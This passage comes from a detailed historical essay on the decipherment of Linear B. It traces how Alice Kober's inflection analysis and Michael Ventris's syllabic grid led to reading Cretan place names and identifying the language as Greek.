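Sign 12 also connects this finding to the triplets. The word for "total", which appears at the foot of lists, ends in 12 in one gender and 31 in the other. If the consonant belongs to the stem, as it does in *domin-*, then 12 and 31 share it. The triplet independently links 12 to 41, so all three signs should begin with the same consonant. Ventris later grouped them together in his own, much larger set of links.

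Kober also inferred, against the general opinion of the time, that Linear A and Linear B recorded different languages. The word before the sum on Linear A tablets differs from the one on Linear B tablets, and she found no sign in Linear A of the kind of inflection that was noticeable in Linear B. At most 15 sign-groups were identical among the roughly 700 published in Linear B and 400 in Linear A. Her evidence was better than the difference in weights and measures that Bennett found in 1950, because it came from the languages themselves.

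### Place names taken for cases

The short form in Kober's triplets is the name of a Cretan town, and the two longer forms are the masculine and feminine of an adjective made from it, as Ventris proposed in 1952. The forms are related as *Canada* is to *Canadian*. Kober was wrong to treat them as cases of one noun, like *dominus* and *domini*.

Her links between signs remained correct because her argument required only that the three forms share a stem ending in a consonant and that their endings begin with vowels. The forms didn't have to be cases. An ending that turns a name into an adjective meets those conditions as well as one that marks possession. For example, *Canada* and *Canadian*, written in open syllables and without the final *n*, would be *ca-na-da* and *ca-na-di-a*. An investigator who mistook the second for a genitive of the first would still be right that *da* and *di* begin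 with the same consonant. Her columns, which grouped signs by vowel, were correct for a similar reason. They required only that every town take the same pair of adjective endings, whatever those endings meant.

Kober was also partly right about inflection in the triplets, since the last sign of the longer forms, 36 or 57, marks gender. Linear B nouns do have cases, which Ventris found in words outside the triplets.

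The mistake still mattered. A town can keep its name for centuries, so town names are among the few words in an unknown language whose sounds a decipherer may know in advance. As long as the triplets were read as noun cases, they could show which signs shared a consonant but not which consonant it was. Chadwick calls the idea that the triplets were place names the key supposition of Ventris's last Work Note, and remarks that Kober had not taken that step.

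### How much Ventris owed her

Ventris at first rejected Kober's main finding, that the changing endings were inflection. On 23 May 1948, soon after her table appeared, he sent her a six-page letter arguing against it. According to Wheeler, he called the endings "alternative name-formations" and added that Etruscan, which he believed was related to the language of the tablets, showed no sign of inflection. He was nearer the truth than Kober about the triplets, since adjectives made from town names could fairly be called name-formations. But his general conclusion was wrong, and Etruscan was unrelated to the language of the tablets.

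Ventris came round over the next three years. Early in 1950 he sent a dozen scholars a questionnaire about the state of research. Kober replied that she thought the questionnaire a waste of time. In his contribution to the resulting report, Ventris wrote that the first step must be to establish how alternating signs were related, before anyone assigned them sounds. Kober had worked this way for years, while everyone else, Chadwick notes, had concentrated on finding sounds. By August 1951 Ventris was compiling his own list of words that seemed inflected.

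Writers on the decipherment disagree about how much it owed to Kober. Chadwick calls her work the most valuable contribution before Ventris's and her solutions "partial, but none the less a real step forward", but says that Ventris went far beyond her. Wheeler thinks this understates her role and that there would have been no decipherment without her analysis. Margalit Fox, whose book *The Riddle of the Labyrinth* (2013) draws on Kober's papers, takes a similar view, saying in the BBC's *Alice Kober* that Kober "built the methodological bridge that Ventris triumphantly crossed".

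Ventris gave Kober more credit than Chadwick did. In a lecture in Copenhagen in August 1954, he called her articles the first systematic programme of research on the Linear B texts that deliberately stopped short of assigning sounds. Palaima reports that Ventris spent two full pages on her demonstration of inflection and traced the grid back to her table. Ventris also explained that the grid soon makes anyone's bad guesses obvious, because a guess at the sound of one sign constrains the sounds of every other sign in its row and column. The lecture was not published until 1958, and Chadwick did not use it in the book that became the standard account.

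The layout of the grid is the weaker part of the case for Kober. Palaima himself describes it as a natural way to arrange the signs of such a script, and a scholar who had realised that signs could share a consonant or a vowel might well have drawn one unprompted. The method for filling the grid was harder to find, and Kober had it before Ventris. She published the argument from endings to shared consonants in 1948, when he still denied that there was any inflection, and in 1951 he built his own grid largely on that argument. He did not copy her entries, which Wheeler thinks was sensible because he would have inherited any mistakes. It is harder to establish that no one would have deciphered the script without her. Bennett's edition of the Pylos tablets would have given Ventris hundreds of inflected words in any case, and he might have changed his mind.

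No one can know what Kober would have done with those texts. According to *Archives revive interest in forgotten life* (2003), she set her own research aside for her last three years, while critically ill, to do editorial and secretarial work for Myres on the Knossos tablets. Chadwick had no doubt that she would have played a leading part if she had lived. Wheeler is less sure that she would have moved as quickly as Ventris, because Kober refused to assign sounds to signs even in her private notebook. Ventris tried out sounds in almost every grid he drew. By Fox's count, 70 per cent of the sounds in his first Work Note were wrong, but she thinks they still sped up the decipherment.

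## Building the grid of shared consonants and vowels

Kober built her ten-sign table from a single type of word. Bennett's 1951 edition of the Pylos tablets gave Ventris much more material, and he looked for anything that linked one sign to another. Clerks' spelling mistakes helped, as did counts of where in a word each sign stood.

Ventris set out his results in the 176 foolscap pages of his Work Notes. A few years later he gave his own account of the work in a chapter that *The New Documents in Mycenaean Greek* (2024) still includes. The Work Notes are better evidence of how the grid developed, because he wrote them before he knew the answer. Chadwick remarks that nobody could accuse Ventris of claiming afterwards that a lucky discovery came from method, since the notes show all his mistakes.

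### Signs that mostly begin words

Ventris tabulated how often each sign occurred at the beginning, middle and end of words. Most Linear B words have three or four signs, so a sign equally likely to occur in any position would come first in a quarter to a third of its occurrences. Signs 08, 38 and 61 were much more common than the rest at the beginning. Signs 08 and 38 rarely occurred anywhere else, while 61 was also fairly common at the end.

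Evans already had an explanation for two of them. He called 08 the double axe and 61 the throne and sceptre, and he thought they were determinatives, like the unpronounced signs in Egyptian that tell the reader what class of thing a word names, such as a god or a town. But 08 and 61 also occur inside words, where a silent label for the whole word makes little sense. Evans's theory could be right only if each sign had two uses, as a label at the beginning of a word and as an ordinary syllable elsewhere.

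A syllabary of open syllables explains the same facts more simply. In such a script, *America* would be written *a-me-ri-ca*. The clerk needs a plain vowel sign for the first *a*, because no consonant comes before it, but the signs for *me*, *ri* and *ca* already include their vowels. Inside a word he needs a plain vowel sign only when one vowel follows another, as in *idea* (*i-de-a*). Signs for plain vowels should therefore be common at the beginning of words and rare in the middle, whatever the language.

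The Cypriot syllabary offered a check, and its signs for *a* and *e* are distributed in this way. Its other vowel signs fit less well, because Greek often uses those vowels in diphthongs or after another vowel. The test should therefore find some vowels and miss others. In Linear B it found signs 08, 38 and 61, now read as *a*, *e* and *o*, but missed 28 (*i*) and 10 (*u*). Sign 10 often stands at the end of a word, so its distribution was very different from that of 08.

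Chadwick is slightly more confident that signs 08 and 38 are vowels than that 61 is. One reason for doubt about 61 is that Ventris found it was sometimes a prefix, and a common prefix would make a sign frequent at the beginning of words whether or not it was a vowel. Its use at the end of words is easier to explain, since some nouns formed what Ventris took for the genitive by adding 61, where it follows another vowel.

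### The joined-on "and"

Sign 78 was common at the end of words. One Pylos list of weighed goods has a heading of twelve words, and seven of them end in 78. A case ending might do that, if all seven words were in the same case. But the heading also contains one word in two forms:

- 70-27-04-27
- 11-02-70-27-04-27-78

The clerk wrote the signs 11-02 before the word and 78 after it without changing the word. Evidence like this persuaded Ventris that sign 78 meant "and" and was attached to the end of a word.

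If he had taken 78 for an inflection, he might have wrongly concluded from these two forms that 27 and 78 shared a consonant. Sign 27 is *re* and 78 is *qe* (*q* stands for a sound like *kw*).

He identified some prefixes in the same way, by finding words that occurred both with and without them. One was 61, which occasionally alternated with 36, and another was 61-39. The alternation was itself a clue to the sounds, since 61 and 36 are *o* and *jo* and share a vowel. (The letter *j* in these transcriptions stands for the sound of English *y*.)

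### Two spellings of one word

Clerks sometimes spelt the same word in two ways. If two sign-groups are long, occur in similar contexts and differ in only one sign, they are probably spellings of the same word, and the signs that differ probably sound alike. Ventris found 08-27-03-20-61 written elsewhere as 08-27-11-20-61, which suggested that 03 and 11 were related.

Corrections were even better evidence. When a clerk rubbed out a sign in damp clay and wrote another over it, the first often remained legible. One clerk wrote a man's name as 38-03-31-06-37, then changed the 38 to 28. The name occurs in identical formulas elsewhere, so he was almost certainly writing the same word and had confused two similar sounds.

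Chadwick compares such spelling mistakes to his own typing errors. He often hit *w* or *r* when he meant *e*, and someone who collected enough of his errors could work out that the three keys were next to each other, and eventually reconstruct the whole keyboard. Spelling mistakes are harder to use because the syllables a clerk confuses may share a consonant, like *do* and *du*, or a vowel, like *do* and *to*, and the mistake alone does not show which.

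Chadwick lists eight pairs of signs that Ventris linked by their spelling. The sounds that scholars now accept show what each pair had in common:

| Signs that replace each other | Accepted sounds | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| 38 and 28 | *e*, *i* | Both are plain vowels |
| 03 and 11 | *pa*, *po* | Consonant |
| 44 and 70 | *ke*, *ko* | Consonant |
| 14 and 51 | *do*, *du* | Consonant |
| 60 and 76 | *ra*, *rja* | Consonant and vowel |
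| 38 and 46 | *e*, *je* | Vowel |
| 14 and 42 | *do*, *wo* | Vowel |
| 44 and 74 | *ke*, *ze* | Vowel |

All eight links were real, but three of the linked pairs did not belong in the same row of the grid.

### Endings that share a consonant

Inflection supplied more links between signs than spelling did, and Ventris could usually tell whether the signs shared a consonant or a vowel. In August 1951 he listed 159 words from Pylos that seemed to be inflected, and he made similar lists for Knossos.

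To compare the cases of a noun he first had to recognise them. On some tablets each line contained the same formula and a different word, probably a personal name. He took the form of the name there to be the nominative, the ordinary form of the noun. When the same names occurred in other formulas they often had different endings. After the word 03-02, for example, a name always took one particular form, which he called "prepositional" because 03-02 behaved like a preposition. One such name has these forms:

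| Case, as Ventris labelled it | Signs |
|---|---|
| Nominative | 11-02-10-04-10 |
| Genitive | 11-02-10-04-42 |
| Prepositional | 11-02-10-04-75 |

Only the last sign changes. By Kober's argument for signs 12 and 41, signs 10, 42 and 75 should begin with the same consonant, the last one in the stem.

A long list of such words was bound to contain some false links, as Ventris said himself. Two unrelated words might look like forms of one word, or a noun might take an ending that began with a consonant of its own. He thought a link was likely to be right if it occurred several times in different words. Chadwick prints the probable ones, which form ten groups containing 25 signs:

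- 02, 60
- 05, 37
- 06, 30, 52
- 10, 40, 42, 54, 75
- 12, 31, 41
- 32, 78
- 36, 46
- 38, 28
- 44, 70
- 53, 76

In nine of the groups, all the signs turned out to share a consonant or, in the case of 38 and 28, to have none. The exception is the group with five signs, in which 40, 42, 54 and 75 are *wi*, *wo*, *wa* and *we* but 10 is *u*. That mistake is understandable, because the stem of these nouns ends in a sound that is *u* at the end of a word and *w* before a vowel. The list makes the method look a little more reliable than it was, because it leaves out Ventris's weaker links.

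### Endings that share a vowel

Kober had found her columns by assuming that all her words took the same endings. Ventris applied the idea to masculine and feminine words.

Italian adjectives show how this works. *Buono*, *nuovo* and *caro* become *buona*, *nuova* and *cara* in the feminine. Written in syllables, the masculine words end in *no*, *vo* and *ro* and the feminine ones in *na*, *va* and *ra*. Someone who could not read the signs, but could tell from pictures of men and women which words were masculine and which were feminine, would conclude that the three masculine endings shared one vowel and the three feminine endings another.

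In Linear B the ideograms for MAN and WOMAN showed the gender, and Ventris found four pairs of endings:

| Masculine | Feminine | Accepted sounds |
|---|---|---|
| 02 | 60 | *ro*, *ra* |
| 12 | 31 | *so*, *sa* |
| 36 | 57 | *jo*, *ja* |
| 42 | 54 | *wo*, *wa* |

All four are correct. Ventris doubted the pair 36 and 57, because he was inclined to think that words ending in 57 were plurals.

He extended the idea to other endings. If a group of nouns formed their genitive in the same way, the last signs of those genitives should share a vowel too. He therefore began with a column for each function, such as masculine, feminine or a particular case, and put each sign in the column for the endings where it occurred. There were more functions than vowels, so he later had to merge some columns. In Italian, for instance, *-e* marks both the feminine plural of *buona* and the singular of *grande*,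 so a table arranged by function would at first have two columns for the same vowel.

### Four versions in six months

On 3 September 1951, in Work Note 15, Ventris proposed adding a second dimension to his table of consonants, so that it would become "the skeleton of a true table of phonetic values". He thought a few known sounds would then be enough to complete the system. He preferred to wait for the full Knossos texts, but acknowledged that a lucky accident might lead to the solution at any time.

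Ventris drew the next version in Athens on 28 September 1951. It had five columns for the vowels and fifteen rows for the consonants, with extra rows for plain vowels and for what he called semi-vowels. He drew the signs he was unsure of smaller. The column headings described how the signs behaved, without giving them sounds. For example, one column held signs that were more often feminine than masculine.

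In November 1951, Ventris corrected the third column with a new argument based on the sign before the ending. Nouns whose nominative ended in sign 10 all formed their other cases alike, with signs 42 and 75, and he noticed that only certain signs ever stood immediately before these endings. English has a similar pattern in *bakery*, *grocery* and *fishery*. Written in syllables, as *ba-ke-ry*, *gro-ce-ry* and *fi-she-ry*, they have three different signs before *ry*, all containing *e*. If the ending in 10 always followed the same vowel, every sign that occurred before it belonged in one column.

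This gave Ventris eleven signs: 04, 09, 13, 24, 27, 38, 44, 55, 72, 75 and 78. All of them contain *e* except 55, which is *nu*. Chadwick calls this an excellent move. It also showed that Ventris could learn about a sign's vowel without knowing its consonant. Signs 09 (*se*) and 13 (*me*) had not been on the September grid, and he could now put them in a column although he had no row for either.

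Work Note 17, of February 1952, contained the last grid that Ventris circulated before he identified the language. He renumbered the rows, put doubtful placings in brackets and for the first time suggested what some of the vowels and consonants might be.

### How good the February grid was

The accepted sounds make it possible to mark this grid row by row. The table leaves out the bracketed placings:

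| Row | Signs and their accepted sounds | Out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vowels | 61 *o*, 08 *a* | None |
| I | 59 *ta*, 57 *ja* | Both |
| II | 40 *wi*, 10 *u*, 75 *we*, 42 *wo*, 54 *wa* | 10 |
| III | 39 *pi*, 03 *pa*, 11 *po* | None |
| IV | 46 *je*, 36 *jo* | None |
| V | 14 *do*, 01 *da*, 51 *du* | None |
| VI | 37 *ti*, 05 *to*, 66 *tja* | None |
| VII | 41 *si*, 12 *so*, 55 *nu*, 31 *sa* | 55 |
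| VIII | 30 *ni*, 52 *no*, 24 *ne*, 06 *na* | None |
| IX | 73 *mi*, 15 *mo*, 80 *ma* | None |
| X | 70 *ko*, 44 *ke* | None |
| XI | 53 *ri*, 76 *rja* | None |
| XII | 60 *ra*, 02 *ro*, 27 *re*, 26 *ru*, 33 *rai* | None |
| XIII | 28 *i*, 38 *e* | None |
| XIV | 13 *me* | Alone in its row |
| XV | 32 *qo*, 78 *qe*, 58 *su* | 58 |

Ventris had placed 46 signs without brackets. Forty of them share a consonant, or the lack of one, with the rest of their row. Five do not, and sign 13 has no neighbour to compare it with. The rows had been almost as accurate in September, when 39 out of 47 signs matched.

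Chance cannot explain the accuracy of the February grid. Its rows contain 53 pairs of signs, and 43 are right. Random placing would have produced about three, because the script has about sixty ordinary signs in thirteen series, so two signs picked at random share a consonant about one time in sixteen.

The score falls from 40 to 36 if each consonant may have only one row, because Ventris had split some series between two rows. The plain vowels are in the top row and also in row XIII, where he had put 28 and 38 as though they began with a consonant, although the count of initial signs was evidence that 38 was a vowel. The signs for *r* occupy rows XI and XII, and 13 belongs with the other *m* signs in row IX.

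About 33 of the 46 signs were in the right column as well as the right row. The *e* column was the most accurate, thanks to the November correction. Ventris's *i* column was less accurate, and wrongly included 61 (*o*), 46 (*je*) and 60 (*ra*). The fourth column had no label and contained signs with several different vowels.

Two of the errors in the columns contradicted his own table of masculine and feminine endings. The table grouped 42 with 02, 12 and 36, but 10 already occupied the place in row II where 42 belonged, so he moved 42 to the fourth column. The table also grouped 60 with 31 and 54, which have the vowel *a*.

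He was right to mark his uncertain placements with brackets. Six signs had only a bracketed row, and he was right about just one of them, 04 (*te*), which he put with the *t* signs. Row IV, his bracketed alternative for 57, was also correct.

The sounds Ventris suggested were much less accurate than his arrangement of the signs. He had the four labelled vowels right, but Chadwick counted only six of the fifteen consonants as right or nearly right. Ventris had taken most of them from attempts to match the endings with Etruscan. Judson also finds that many of the sounds on this grid are wrong but the relationships between the signs are mostly accurate. The wrong sounds did little harm because Ventris had not used them to decide where the signs went.

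The grid had become a table of Greek syllables by 18 June, when Ventris sent Bennett a new version. *Unlocking the Secrets of Ancient Writing* (2000), an exhibition catalogue by Thomas Palaima, Elizabeth Pope and Kent Reilly, reproduces that version with Bennett's corrections marked on it.

### How a false link gives itself away

The grid could be more accurate than some of the evidence for it because a false link usually conflicts with true ones. For example, clerks exchanged signs 14 and 42 in spelling. If Ventris had taken them to share a consonant, he would have had to put 14 in row II with 42. Sign 14 was also linked to 51, so the other *d* signs would have followed it. Row II would then have contained eight signs, but a row has room for only five, one for each vowel. Several places would have had two signs each, which should not happen in a simple syllabary.

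Case endings linked sign 42 to 75 and gender linked it to 54, so different words and different kinds of change supported its place in row II. The single spelling link between 42 and 14 was weaker evidence. Ventris kept 14 in a row with 51 and 01, and 14 and 42 turned out to share a vowel. The link between 38 and 46 can be rejected for the same reason, because the inflected words joined 46 to 36.

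Two other links matched ones that Ventris had found in the endings. One came from a man's name in which sign 38 had been corrected to 28, and the other from the exchange of signs 44 and 70. Links could also be combined to connect signs that never replaced each other. For example, the word for "total" and Kober's triplets had together connected 31 with 41.

A false link could survive if nothing contradicted it. Clerks interchanged signs 44 (*ke*) and 74 (*ze*), and since Ventris had little other evidence about 74, he put it in the row with 44, though in brackets. He also misplaced sign 59, a common sign, probably because the case endings gave no evidence about its consonant. Nouns that end in 59, such as 08-39-32-59, keep it in the genitive and add 61, so no other sign takes its place.

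The limit of five signs to a row could also mislead. Clerks wrote signs 60 and 76 in place of each other, and Ventris could have used that link to join rows XI and XII, which both contain *r* signs. He kept the rows apart, perhaps because the combined row would have had seven signs, and so missed a true link. Linear B has a few extra signs for more complicated syllables, such as 76 for *rja* and 33 for *rai*, which don't fit in a table of consonants and vowels.

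### Twenty labels for seventy-five signs

A grid of fifteen consonants and five vowels has 75 places. Once the signs are placed in it, a decipherer has to find only twenty sounds, the fifteen consonants and the five vowels, because the sound of each sign follows from its row and column. Without the grid, he would have to find the sounds of up to 75 signs one at a time, and a correct guess about one would not help with the others.

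Suppose someone learnt that 31 was *sa* and 52 was *no*. On the February grid, 12 is in the same row as 31 and the same column as 52, so it must be *so*. Sign 06 is in the same row as 52 and the same column as 31, so it must be *na*. Identifying a sign in a new row would give that row's consonant and, once all five vowels were known, the sounds of the other signs in the row. Fifteen signs, one from each row and with all five columns represented, would be enough to read all 75.

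The risk grows in the same way, because a mistake about one sign can spoil the sounds of the four others in its row and the fourteen others in its column. A bad guess therefore soon became obvious, as Ventris later said in his Copenhagen lecture. He still needed some sounds to start with, and he could not get those from the arrangement of the signs.

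## Fixing the sounds: the Cretan place names

Ventris got his first reliable sounds from the names of towns. He set out the argument in the last of his Work Notes, dated 1 June 1952 and headed "Are the Knossos and Pylos tablets written in Greek?" He called the note "a frivolous digression" because he expected the answer to be no. For twelve years he had thought the language was related to Etruscan, and almost no specialist believed it could be Greek.

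### Why scholars had ruled out Greek

The main obstacle was Evans's theory that the people of Bronze Age Crete were not Greeks and had ruled the mainland. Few archaeologists questioned it openly. A. J. B. Wace, whom Chadwick calls the most courageous of those who did, could not dig in Greece for a considerable time as a result.

Evans was convinced that Linear B could not contain Greek, and he kept to this view even when a tablet from Knossos seemed to contradict it. The tablet had two lines of horses' heads with numbers. One head in each line was smaller than the others and had no mane, and the same two-sign word stood before it both times. The two signs resembled Cypriot signs read as *po-lo*, and the Greek for "foal" is *polos*. Evans noticed this and, with obvious reluctance, rejected the reading, which was in fact right. A single short word is weak evidence, since anyone who tries Cypriot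 sounds on enough words will find something that looks Greek. But this word stood beside pictures of what seemed to be young horses, which was a good reason to look further.

Earlier attempts to read Cretan texts as Greek had not made the idea more convincing. In 1930 the Swedish archaeologist Axel Persson used Cypriot sounds to read marks on a jar from Asine, on the mainland, as the name of the god Poseidon. Ventris later examined the jar and concluded that the marks were not writing. In 1931 F. Melian Stawell published a Greek reading of the Phaistos Disk. She named the object that each sign seemed to show, shortened the name to a syllable, and expanded each syllable into a word, producing lines such as "Arise, Saviour! Listen, Goddess, Rhea!"

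In 1940, when he was eighteen, Ventris proposed Etruscan as the language of the tablets in an article for the *American Journal of Archaeology*. The guess was reasonable, because an ancient tradition held that the Etruscans had come to Italy from the Aegean. He tried to fit Etruscan to the tablets and admitted that the results were negative, but he did not give up the idea. In the same article he wrote that the theory that Minoan was Greek rested on "a deliberate disregard for historical plausibility".

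He came close to the answer in November 1951. Some men's names ended in sign 10, and he was looking for a similar ending in names that Greek had borrowed from an older language. He remarked that the Greek ending *-eus* was "an almost perfect equivalent". He even mentioned that the tablets might be in Greek, but thought it unlikely from the word endings he had seen. He was then assuming that the clerks wrote a final *s* as *se*, as the Cypriots did, and on that assumption the endings could not be Greek. He went back to Etruscan, and as late as 20 March 1952, in Work Note 19, he was searching it for parallels to the ending 41, which is now read *si* and often marks a Greek dative plural.

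### Why the triplets looked like town names

Work Note 20 starts with the words from which Kober had made her triplets. Ventris had suggested to Myres in February that some of these words might be place names, and he now gave his reasons. He was satisfied that they were not names of people, yet they headed lists of very different goods. They often recurred in a fixed order. At each palace, about a dozen of them made up a disproportionate share of the entries. Town names would follow this pattern, because a palace deals with the same towns year after year, for goods of every kind.

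Ventris also had a parallel from outside Greece in the accounts of Ugarit, a city on the Syrian coast. Its clerks kept them in the same period, in a script that scholars could read, and listed "towns and corporations". Ventris proposed that the Linear B words were the equivalent. He took the few that occurred at both Knossos and Pylos to be corporations, and those that occurred at only one of the palaces to be the towns and villages around it. The two longer forms in each triplet would then be masculine and feminine adjectives made from the town's name.

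Judson points out that places often keep their names when the local language changes. Several English rivers are still called Avon, from the Celtic word for "river", more than a thousand years after people nearby stopped speaking Celtic. Greece has many such names, including Athens and Corinth, which have no meaning in Greek and probably come from an earlier people. So even if the clerks at Knossos had written in Etruscan or an unknown language, some of the towns on their lists might still appear in Greek literature under nearly the same names.

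### Three starting guesses

Ventris needed a few sounds before he could look for any particular town. He made three guesses:

1. **Sign 08 is *a*.** It was by far the commonest sign at the beginning of words, which suggested a plain vowel, and *a* was the likeliest one. It also resembled the Cypriot sign for *a*, as Judson adds.
2. **The row of sign 06 has the consonant *n*.** Sign 06 looked like the Cypriot *na*.
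3. **The column of sign 37 has the vowel *i*.** Sign 37 was almost identical to the Cypriot *ti*. Signs from this column were also common before 57, which he thought was *ja*, and never occurred before 61, which he thought was *i*.

His argument from signs 57 and 61 depended on how people pronounce adjacent vowels. They tend to put a *y* sound between *i* and *a*, so a clerk might well write *i-ja*. They rarely say *i* twice in a row, so the sign for *i* should not follow a syllable that ends in *i*. Ventris was right about the column but wrong to read 61 as *i*. It is *o*, and it never follows a syllable ending in *i* because the clerks wrote the *y* sound there too, using sign 36, *jo*.

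Some of the other support was no better. According to Nash, Ventris felt surer of the *n* because Etruscan used that sound in adjectives and verbs, even though Etruscan had nothing to do with the tablets.

The weakest part of the method was the comparison with Cypriot, which had misled nearly everyone who tried it. In *Il minoico B è greco?*, the Italian linguist Piero Meriggi recalls objecting to it when he was receiving the Work Notes, because similar and even identical signs in the scripts of the ancient Near East often had quite different sounds. Ventris answered that Cypriot and Linear B were much more closely related than those scripts were to one another, but Meriggi was not persuaded.

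Ventris's better defence was that he took little from Cypriot. He relied on 06 and 37, which were among the seven easy matches, and used each to label a whole row or column, where a mistake would soon have shown. His guesses also agreed with each other. If 06 is *na*, its column has the vowel *a*, and 08, which he had guessed was *a*, was already in that column.

### Amnisos, Knossos and Tulissos

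Sign 30 stood where the *n* row met the *i* column, so it had to be *ni*. Ventris looked for a Cretan town whose name should contain that syllable and chose Amnisos, the harbour of Knossos. Homer mentions Amnisos, the Greek archaeologist Spyridon Marinatos had excavated Minoan remains there in the 1930s, and the palace clerks would have had good reason to write about their own port.

A clerk writing this name had to put a vowel between the *m* and the *n*. If he used the vowel of the next syllable, as the Cypriots did, and left off the final *s*, the name would be *a-mi-ni-so*. Ventris therefore needed a word that began with 08 and had 30 as its third sign. He told Bennett in a letter of 26 April that he could find only two. One, which he transcribed as beginning *a-pa-ni*, has the wrong second vowel for Amnisos. The other was 08-73-30-12, the short form of one of Kober's triplets.

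The spelling *a-mi-ni-so* requires the second and third signs, 73 and 30, to have the same vowel. Ventris had put 73 in the same column as 30 the previous September, based on how words changed their endings, and this supported the reading. He could now read 73 as *mi* and 12 as *so*. The same name with 45 added, 08-73-30-12-45, looked like a form meaning "at", "to" or "from" Amnisos.

The gain was much larger than two signs, because *mi* fixed the consonant of one row and *so* fixed the consonant of another as well as the vowel of a column. In February Ventris had not had the right consonant for either row. With the *t* of sign 37, he could now fill in this part of the grid:

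| | *i* | *o* | *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t* | 37 | 05 | |
| *s* | 41 | 12 | 31 |
| *n* | 30 | 52 | 06 |
| *m* | 73 | 15 | 80 |

Another very common name on the Knossos tablets was 70-52-12. The table gives the last two signs as *no* and *so*. Sign 70 was also in the *o* column, but its consonant was unknown, so the word read *?o-no-so*. If the first *o* was another borrowed vowel, the name began with a consonant followed directly by *n*. The obvious candidate was Knossos, spelled *ko-no-so*, which made sign 70 *ko*.

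A rough calculation shows how strong this evidence was. If Ventris had been wrong about Amnisos, the sounds in his table would have been meaningless. About one sign in five is in the *o* column, and only about one in sixty is the sign for *no*, so a word ending in 12 would then have had roughly one chance in 300 of coming out as *?o-no-so*. A lucky match was more likely than that because he would have accepted other known towns, but he had only two other names ending in 12 to try. The name he found was also the one most likely to be common in the archives of Knossos.

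The remaining name was 69-53-12. Ventris could read the end as *so*, and 53 was in the *i* column, in a row whose consonant he thought was *r* or *l*. He suggested *tu-li-so*, for Tulissos, an important town in central Crete. He called this less certain, because 69 was a rare sign that he had never placed on the grid, so he had nothing to check the *tu* against.

Meriggi did not find the names convincing. An adjective from Knossos, *ko-no-si-jo*, is the first word of one fairly large tablet and opens the second line of the largest one, but he pointed out that other words occupy the same positions. Scholars had identified the city of Carchemish in Hittite hieroglyphs on better evidence, because a silent sign marked the word as a place and the word always stood at the same point in a royal genealogy. His criticism is fair for the words in isolation, but it leaves out how the vowels in the names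 agree with the columns of the grid, which Ventris had drawn up before he tried any name.

### Coriander

Ventris next tried a word for a commodity. Clerks at both palaces wrote it beside the same ideogram, which looks rather like a mug with a lid, but they spelt it differently:

| Palace | Signs |
|---|---|
| Knossos | 70-53-57-14-52 |
| Pylos | 70-53-25-01-06 |

Signs 14 and 01 were in the same row of the grid, as were 52 and 06. The two spellings therefore ended in the same consonants and differed only in their vowels, which were both *o* at Knossos and both *a* at Pylos. Ventris took the consonant of 14 and 01 for *t* and read the endings as *-to-no* and *-ta-na*. Using *ko* from the name Knossos, *li* or *ri* from Tulissos and his guess that 57 was *ja*, he read the Knossos word as *ko-ri-ja-to-no*, which is very close to the Greek *koriannon* or *koriandron*, "coriander".

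The word supported the sound values, since he had combined values from the names of two different towns and got the name of a spice that a palace store might well hold. It did not show that the tablets were in Greek. Greek probably borrowed the spice's name from another language, as English did, and the clerks of Knossos could have done the same.

### How the endings turned out to be Greek

None of the readings so far required Greek. Ventris worked out the place names while he was still explaining the texts as Etruscan. In his letter of 26 April, he suggested both Amnisos and Knossos, then interpreted the word after Knossos as Etruscan for "peasants" or "locals".

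The adjectives were the first evidence against the Etruscan theory. The two longer forms of the Amnisos triplet, 08-73-30-41-36 and 08-73-30-41-57, now read *a-mi-ni-si-jo* and *a-mi-ni-si-ja*. The Greek for "of Amnisos" is *Amnisios* in the masculine and *Amnisia* in the feminine. Ventris saw that the spellings matched the Greek exactly if the clerks left out a final *s* or *n*, and an *i* after another vowel, which would make the plurals *Amnisioi* and *Amnisiai* look the same as the singulars. He had already dropped an *s* to read the names of the towns. The rule also answered the old argument from Cypriot spelling that the language was not Greek, since Greek words written this way would rarely end in *se*.

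The rule also explained another ending. Some men's names that ended in sign 36 added a second 36 in what Ventris had called the genitive. He could now read this as *-jo-jo*, which matches the old Greek genitive in *-oio* that Homer uses.

Next he looked at the words for "boy" and "girl", 70-42 and 70-54, which both begin with *ko*. Only one of the Greek words for "boy" could begin that way. In the dialect of Athens it is *koros*, with *kore* for "girl", and in Homer it is *kouros*. Linguists had worked out from such differences that the original forms were *korwos* and *korwa*, and the dialect of Arcadia, in southern Greece, preserves *korwa*. The clerks would have written these as *ko-wo* and *ko-wa* if they also left out an *r* before another consonant. Chadwick calls this assumption daring, but it meant that 70-42 had to be "boy", which Cowley and Evans had got wrong.

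This reading exposed an error in the grid. If 42 is *wo*, it belongs in the *o* column, as Ventris's list of masculine endings had suggested, but sign 10 was in that place. He replaced it with 42, so 10 needed a new vowel. Names that end in 10 have a genitive ending in 42 and another case ending in 75, and the sign before these endings always contains *e*. The declension therefore ran *-e-?*, *-e-wo*, *-e-we*. In November he had compared the ending in 10 with Greek *-eus*. Greek names in *-eus* have an old genitive in *-ewos*, so 10 was *u*. One such name, 11-02-10-04-10, now read *po-ro-u-te-u*, with the genitive *po-ro-u-te-wo*. The third form fitted less well, because he would have expected *-e-wi*. He suggested that *-e-we* might be an old case for location that had died out in classical Greek.

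The mistake about sign 61 was harder to see. Ventris still had 61 in the *i* column, and some names formed their genitive by adding it. Greek could not explain a genitive in *-i*. Feminine names in *-a* could not explain the added sign either, because their genitive ends in *-as*, which would look the same as the ordinary form without the *s*. He noted that one word, 28-46-27-57 (now read *i-je-re-ja*, "priestess"), did have identical forms in the two cases. The names that added 61 were still a difficulty in Work Note 20, but they can be explained if 61 is *o*. The name 08-39-32-59 is then *a-pi-qo-ta*, and its genitive *a-pi-qo-ta-o* has the ending *-ao* that Homer gives to many men's names. The exchange of 61 and 36 as prefixes had already suggested this value, since 36 was in the *o* column.

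The word for "total" was the best evidence in the note, because Ventris could read it without a new guess. Sign 05 shares a row with 37, *ti*, and a column with 12, *so*, which makes it *to*. The two forms, 05-12 and 05-31, are therefore *to-so* and *to-sa*. Greek *tosos* means "so much", or "so many" in the plural, and the clerks would have written both its feminine and its neuter plural as *to-sa*. This fits the meaning and the gender difference that scholars had already established. When he gave 45 the value *de*, the longer version 05-12-45 became *to-so-de*, which is also good Greek. The same sign at the end of Amnisos gave a form meaning "to Amnisos".

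Ventris found the place names without assuming that the language was Greek. He used them to fix the sounds, and Greek endings and words then appeared where he had not been looking for them. Chadwick regretted that their first joint article, published in 1953, blurred this order, so that readers could think the two men had got the sounds from Greek words and then used the town names as a check. The later steps do depend on Greek in one respect, since Ventris had to try a Greek word for "boy" to discover that it fitted.

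### The "Greek chimera"

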